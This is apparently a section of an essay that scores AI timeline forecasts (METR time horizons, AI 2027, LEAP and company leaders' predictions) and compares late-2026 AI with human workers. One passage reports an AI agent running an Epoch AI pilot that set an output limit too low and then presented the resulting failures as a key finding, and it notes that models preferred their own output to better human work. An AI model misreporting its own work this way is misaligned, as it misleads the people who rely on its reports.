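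Other kinds of work have very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, or a delay of about two and a half years at 131 days per doubling. The horizon for self-driving doubled only every 20 months, so the gap between driving and programming was widening.

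METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result is directly relevant to the second step of AI 2027, since a superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at deciding what is worth testing.

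### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. The main target was the assumption of accelerating growth, to which the authors had given substantial weight. On that assumption each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, an endless series of doublings takes

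D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 × D

months in total. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. titotal demonstrated that changing the starting horizon to a tiny fraction of a second hardly delayed the superhuman coder. A forecast that is supposed to rest on measured ability ought to depend on it more than that.

titotal also complained that the assumed curve fitted the past poorly, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not show the curve their model used.

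Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500 in thanks. Despite the critique, they maintained their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They expected growth in AI's time horizon to accelerate because the skills needed for a two-year project are probably not very different from those needed for a one-year project, which should make later doublings easier. They also argued that if AI can eventually do everything people can, its horizon must at some point exceed any finite length.

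That argument makes some acceleration plausible, but it does not support the 10% figure or show when the acceleration should begin. The early data did not settle the matter. After METR measured GPT-5, β-redex, a commenter on tdo's post, noted that the scenario's accelerating curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR measured that year, had a 50% horizon of a little over five hours, so its 80% horizon must have been well short of four. The accelerating curve was too fast for 2025, but the doubling time since 2024 was also much shorter than the original seven months.

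### Later dates, and the press's account of them

On December 31, 2025, the group released a new model of when AI would reach each milestone. Its dates for the automation of coding were much later, mainly because the authors now expected less help from AI before it could do all the coding itself. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder became late 2029. Lifland's was early 2032, according to the AI Futures Project.

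Some newspapers reported this as a retreat from a prediction that AI would arrive, or destroy humanity, in 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead responded in January 2026 with a post subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". They said they had never been confident in 2027 and that their medians had been later even when the scenario came out. The correction was justified, although Kokotajlo's dates had moved later by a year or two. But the scenario's title included the group's most likely year, so it isn't very surprising that reporters treated that year as the forecast. Reporters had done the same with the 2062 in Walsh's title, although that year was a median.

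In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as in the story. They have also put the pace at 70–90%. The scenario has its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication, so a constant pace converts directly into a date:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Months from April 2025 | Superhuman coder |
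|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 70% | 33 | Around the start of 2028 |
| 90% | 26 | May or June 2027 |

Combining different measures into a single pace hides large differences between them. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own grading, AI sped up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted, while AI companies' revenue reached 80% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's chain of steps depends on faster research, which was furthest behind the predictions.

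### Earlier dates in 2026

By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of their reasons concerned the time horizon. They adopted METR's new task set and added three new models, all of which continued the fast trend. They also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

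Over the summer they began to rely less on this measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. That concedes part of titotal's objection. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtracted 1 and estimated how fast the remainder doubled. If uplift were 1.5 and the remainder doubled every six months, uplift would be 2 after six months and 3 after a year. The new method changed their forecast dates only slightly.

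The largest change came in November, after METR had spent time inside Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 2 raised to the power of 0.8. Applying the same calculation to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4.

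A 1.7-fold speed-up put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule, though it had previously been the part furthest behind. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

The group then forecast the superhuman AI researcher, which it now defines as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The authors' medians fell between May and November 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance by the end of 2028. They also saw a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their calculations gave these dates:

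| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI companies' staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

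The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods use the same estimate from the same company, so an error in it would affect all of them. The full model gives the earliest date because it allows AI to keep speeding up its own development. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later because the acceleration had been growing less steeply by then.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A group whose model had given the result a very low probability could reasonably have doubted the measurement as well as the model. Its members moved their median forecasts by about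 a year or more within three months.

Other forecasters thought the change went in the right direction but too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought people should have moved their dates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

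Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that they supported only part of the forecast because they concern the automation of AI research. Getting from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field might require data that a company can collect only slowly, outside its laboratory. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often doubt this step, which METR had not studied. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic was progressing faster partly because its researchers had more computing power for experiments. If so, AI would account for less than 80% of the acceleration.

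### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated these dates with Kokotajlo later in November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. That is 13 years after the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher, but the two events are different. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and still think automating the rest of the economy, including hospitals and building sites, would take until 2040.

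Erdil and Kokotajlo differed less on a question they both answered. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought planning was urgent even at the lower figure.

Erdil attributed the difference to how strongly each of them believed in a software-only singularity, in which AI systems make AI research more efficient without additional chips, and the improved systems find the next improvements sooner. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If each later doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into 18 months. In practice the process would stop at some physical limit, but efficiency could double many times first. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements have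 already been made, the second takes nine months, the third takes more than a year, and progress keeps slowing.

Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give the runaway version more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. The time-horizon trend cannot settle the question, because companies were adding computing power throughout the period METR measured. Nobody has observed how fast AI improves when the supply of chips stays fixed.

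Kokotajlo based his argument on how close full automation of AI research seemed. He thought it slightly more likely than not in 2027, but said it might also come in 2028 or 2029. After that, he expected progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, though he was less sure of this. He thought present weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data models need to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly. In the introduction, Patel says only that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which again leaves out the probability.

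METR's test-design results somewhat favour Erdil, since AI would need better judgement than the models showed to run research by itself. Kokotajlo can reply that METR tested public models, and that its report on Anthropic found research speeding up anyway. That report gives his side more support than it had in the spring, but it describes a twofold speedup with people still directing the work. The runaway process would have to continue for many more doublings after people stopped directing it.

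Each man also predicted what would happen in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These predictions are unusually easy to check, but their coming true would not refute Kokotajlo, who presumably expects the same things and more. A better test will be whether, at the end of 2027, AI companies still employ human researchers to choose their experiments. If they do, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work, the AI Futures Project's medians will have been too early. Its forecasters would have little reason to be astonished, though, because they put the probability of AI taking over this job by then at not far above 50%.

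## Forecasting panels and company leaders scored against recent progress

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions come due at the end of 2027, but the outcomes of many other AI forecasts have already been measured. Professional forecasters, AI experts, members of the public and the heads of AI companies made these forecasts, in several cases about the same things.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI and other threats to humanity, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate predictions, usually about world events. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them over four stages. The institute rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people more accurate. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

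The superforecasters and AI experts mostly could not agree on when advanced AI would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives final median dates of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused that growth.

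"Advanced AI" here was much easier to achieve than HLMI. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. In a survey just after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance, and the AI experts 20%, that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. Some answers were also inconsistent. The superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although a later deadline cannot lower the probability.

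In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are therefore

(0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

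where 1 is the worst possible score. Both groups also underestimated language models on three standard tests.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | AI experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25% | 0.563 |
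| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |

The scores for the three tests make the forecasts look worse than they were. The percentages are presumably the chances forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. A forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given that a 50% chance and received a Brier score of 0.25. Even so, the AI experts did better in every row.

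The experts may have done better on AI because experts tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on. That optimism hurt them on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts in that field $3.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

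### A panel that answers every month

The institute began a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and people who work on policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the experts, five or six a month. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year.

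The experts disagreed widely, but their professions did not explain why. Murphy and colleagues compared the expert groups, which included economists and AI company staff, in pairs on each question. They found a statistically significant difference in only 7.8% of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can tell whether they have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes were small, given that AI overtook several of the panel's forecasts during those nine months.

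The superforecasters' AGI date has moved further than the experts'. In spring 2026 their median, assuming AGI comes before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' 2050. In 2022 superforecasters had been 14 years later than AI experts, using a much easier definition of AGI. Some of the shift may be due to differences in who answered each time.

The panel's best-known early figure, a "23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, was a mistake. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, and Murphy and colleagues presented it as a probability. But a forecaster who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should also answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. In an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute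 credited titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, with a full explanation of the error, and the institute revised its report.

### LEAP's forecasts and the results

The forecasts in this table come from the institute's own reports, except the one for revenue. That forecast and most of the later results come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

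| Measure | Median forecast | When made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Mid-2025 | About 40% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Mid-2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | Late 2025 | At least 33% almost at once |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | Late 2025 | The same |
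| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | Autumn 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | Not stated | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. In a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teams of four or five strong students and specialists solved an average of 19% of a sample in four and a half hours. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to solve 90% or more of the problems by the end of 2030, but AI did so more than four years before that date.

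LiveCodeBench Pro consists of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the panel's survey had only just closed when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on it, the experts' forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the hard set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15. The forecast was much too low, but the test is too small to measure precisely how much better the models had become. A model that solves five of 15 problems might have a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%.

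The experts' forecasts for time horizons are also odd. When the spring survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The experts expected this horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which would require it to double about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Yet they did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which allows at least three years for only 1.2 further doublings. Either they expected progress to slow sharply in 2027 or they did not check one answer against the other. The superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have passed eight hours around November 2026.

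The forecast for AI use at work was also too low, but probably because it started from a low estimate, not because the experts underestimated growth. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI had assisted 2% of American work hours in 2024, and the median expert expected 4% in 2025. The researchers who produced the 2% figure then revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Actual use in 2025 was 5.7%, about 40% above that midpoint, whereas the experts had forecast a doubling. The 40% is rough because the revised range is wide.

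Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion that month. But Todd had predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, and he thinks revenue is the one measure on which he may have been too optimistic.

LEAP's robotaxi question should show sooner than the AGI dates whether the experts or the superforecasters are more accurate. Driverless cars made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expects 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 2% and 8%.

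### The forecasts that held

One group forecast benchmark results well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The last estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was also close, at 42.4% from 22 people.

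LEAP's experts forecast 31% several months later, when they should have known more. The most likely reason is again the starting point. OpenAI had announced 24% for its o3 model just before AI Digest's survey closed, whereas LEAP gave its panelists 19%, the best score Epoch AI had measured itself.

The AI Digest group's forecasts were nearly right for a test of machine-learning research, somewhat too high for a test of routine programming (88% against 80.9%) and 20 points too low for a test of hacking. The group did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. It expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The median forecasts put the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of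 three dangers at 60%, 30% and 65%. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about what a person would get by answering 50% each time.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had a large one. They deserve only modest credit for this, because an assumption of no change would have done as well, as it did in the 2022 tournament. AI has also affected GDP through company spending on it. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who attributed roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. The forecasters were right that AI had not yet done enough of people's work to noticeably change GDP or employment.

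LEAP's forecast for jobs cannot be scored yet. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected the number to fall by 4% or more.

### Metaculus and its AGI questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which has two long-running questions about AGI. The "weak" question requires one system to pass a collection of language, exam and video-game tests. The "strong" question requires a system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on questions across many subjects and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The system must meet every condition, so an AI that could do all office work but could not build the car would leave the strong question open.

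When the 2022 tournament closed, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance to weak AGI by 2028 and to strong AGI by 2040. The tournament's definition fell between the two in difficulty, yet its superforecasters reached 50% only at 2060, twenty years later than the Metaculus date for strong AGI. Some forecasters with good records expected faster progress. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small team of them, gave a system able to pass a demanding Turing test a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050.

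The 2028 date is little more than a year away. Whether it proves right may depend on details that have little to do with intelligence. For example, a company has no commercial reason to make its best language model learn Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984.

### What the heads of the companies said

The leaders of the main AI companies have given earlier dates than any of the panels. Most of the statements in the table come from Murphy and colleagues, who collected them for comparison with LEAP. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date, which the company gave in a submission to the White House. The statuses are as of December 2026.

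| Speaker and date | Statement | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), 2023 | In two or three years a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2026 | Met |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Pending |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months AI will be "writing 90 percent of" code | September 2025 | Missed |
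| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Pending |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Pending |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, though arguable |
| Altman, January 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during" President Trump's second term | January 2029 | Pending |
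| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | His company and its partners are "close to solving" a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half" | July 2026 | Missed |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | 2035 | Pending |
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI will probably exceed "the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025" | End of 2025 | Missed |
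| Musk, August 2025 | "Your estimates are about right", to someone who expected AI and robots to replace all jobs by 2030 | 2030 | Pending |

*2025 in AI predictions* lists Amodei's forecast about code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts that forecast as missed, along with Altman's about agents and Musk's about 2025. By August 2026 the site had settled five of the 12 forecasts it follows and found one correct. But it picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Its verdict on Altman is also harsh, because he said only that agents might join the workforce, and programmers were already using them in 2025. Amodei was wrong about the date, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

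Anthropic's demanding definition of "powerful AI" requires intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of "Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but that is only one discipline. OpenAI could say that Altman's forecast has already come true, since its president has announced "the AGI era".

### Do short dates just help the companies?

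An obvious reason to distrust these statements is that the speakers profit from them. Investors who believe AGI is two years away are more likely to pay for data centres today. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". Todd's March 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that such a date was a real possibility, but one reader thought company leaders' opinions should count as "a weak data point". The reader added that Amodei had promised something like AGI within two or three years, but in that 2023 interview Amodei gave that timeline for a model that could hold a conversation.

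Todd now finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, while nearly everyone else was too cautious. Someone would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, since critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype in his own article. But he also reports his own mistakes, including predicting much slower progress in mathematics and programming than occurred.

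Forecasts about the Millennium problems are a small test of whether to listen to the companies. LEAP's median expert in 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues found that panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's claim that his company was close to solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities mostly dismissed the claim or didn't mention it. One instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. In September 2026 an OpenAI model, not one of Google's, produced a proof for Navier–Stokes. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The prize rules alone require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the proof can't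 win the prize by the end of 2027, and some of the low forecasts could be defended on that technicality.

Hassabis was wrong about his own company, but he had a better sense of how close AI was than most of the independent experts. Company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, which can make their forecasts more accurate, but their desire for investment can also make their predicted dates too early. Musk's missed forecast shows that this bias can be large.

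Todd's correction multiplies the time a forecast allows by between one and three, so it moves distant dates by more than "slightly early" suggests. Amodei's January 2025 statement allowed three years, and tripling that moves his date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2033. Tripling Hassabis's five to ten years moves his date to as late as 2055. Todd derived the rule from claims about the next few months, and it may not apply to longer periods. If it does, Hassabis's forecast is compatible with the 2050 date that LEAP's experts gave.

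### From benchmark scores to human-level AI

People who predicted benchmarks well did not agree about when human-level AI would come. In AI Digest's survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect rapid progress on tests but a late date for human-level AI if they think the tests are a poor measure of the ability to do real work. It considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions likewise had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

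So a forecaster who was wrong about FrontierMath doesn't necessarily need to change their AGI date, and the size of any change depends on which error they correct for. LEAP's experts expected the FrontierMath score to take about five and a half years to climb from 19% to 75%, but it took less than a quarter of that time. If AGI also came four times as fast as they expected in spring 2026, it would arrive in 2032 instead of 2050. But AI use at work grew more slowly than they had forecast, and correcting for that error would put AGI after 2050.

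Neither measure is close to what the definitions of HLMI describe. FrontierMath covers one subject, and use at work depends on how quickly companies change their habits. One LEAP panelist argued that the hardest parts of a job would matter more as AI sped up the rest, just as a blocked Suez Canal does more damage when there is more shipping. On that view, benchmark scores can rise quickly for years before AI replaces a whole occupation.

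Even the best recent forecasters keep having to revise their estimates. Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative" a month later. Todd identifies two causes of his own errors. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a steady trend it may take as long as a rise from 10% to 20%.

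Records of AI's performance on companies' own work are a better guide than mathematics tests or workplace surveys. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its own research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

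A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 131 days, as METR's have since 2023, they would reach any given length about 22 months after horizons on the benchmark did. That would delay human-level AI by much less than the differences between the panels' dates. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the delay would be longer, but four months of data from one company are not enough to estimate how much longer.

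## How AI systems of late 2026 compare with human workers

The experts in Walsh's survey estimated when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. No AI system could do that in December 2026. The best ones did many separate tasks at a professional's level, especially in software and mathematics, but employers couldn't yet rely on them for a whole office job, and robots could do only a little of the world's physical work.

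Few tests measure what the definition describes, so it is hard to judge how far AI is from meeting it. Someone working in a profession has to decide which of many tasks to do next and notice when one has gone wrong, but most tests present the tasks one at a time. Many also compare AI with experienced specialists, which makes AI look weaker than a comparison with a typical worker would.

### Software

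AI probably comes closest to the standard in software, where it already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It also did well on GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI test with tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat humans on software development, and both models are now more than a year old.

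AI systems look weaker on harder tests. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to earn the most money, including software engineering, chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12% in early November. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, called it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar weakness. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it scored a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index but only 164 for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

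A typical engineer might also fail most tasks designed to challenge the best AI, so a score of 12% doesn't mean that the models are worse than a typical engineer. Employers' decisions may be better evidence. AI companies have the strongest models and good reason to save on salaries, yet they still employ software engineers. Many of those engineers may now mostly tell AI what to build and check the result, which is a different job from the one Walsh's respondents had in mind in 2017.

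### Research and analysis

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the best AI agents some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of these tasks, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, though Ho expected AI to manage them by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI then built a larger test, in which six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of new research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

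The graders scored each task by hand against a list of what Epoch AI would expect of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that the company could hand the task over to AI. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported average scores of 82% and 65% for these two newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

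The two newest models had roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two models' 17-point difference at work therefore suggests that the index leaves out something employers care about.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, yet it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output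 to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a worker that has to check its own output.

A score of 82% is further from full automation than it sounds. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. At 65% the chance is just over 1%. To produce an acceptable report half the time, the model would have to meet each requirement about 93% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a bad plan spoils several parts of a report at once, but a high average score can still go with very few usable results.

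Epoch AI's standard is also higher than the one behind the 2062 date. Its employees specialise in studying AI, and a typical analyst might not match them on every task either. A contractor may be the fairer comparison, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Academic research gives a similar result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. But in mathematics, AI has solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for more than a century. *The missing quadrant* describes a "growing chasm" between work that a computer can check, such as a proof, and work that it can't. Fable 5.2's improvement on 5.1 suggests that AI is getting better at the second kind too, at least on a small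 set of tasks at one organisation.

### Office and service work

By late 2025, AI's work on ordinary office tasks was often adequate but seldom excellent. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI's work on tasks from many workplaces. About 65% of the results scored at least 7, which the researchers considered minimally sufficient. The chance of a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%, however long the task. A typical worker's output would presumably score between 7 and 9, so the study doesn't show whether AI had matched typical workers.

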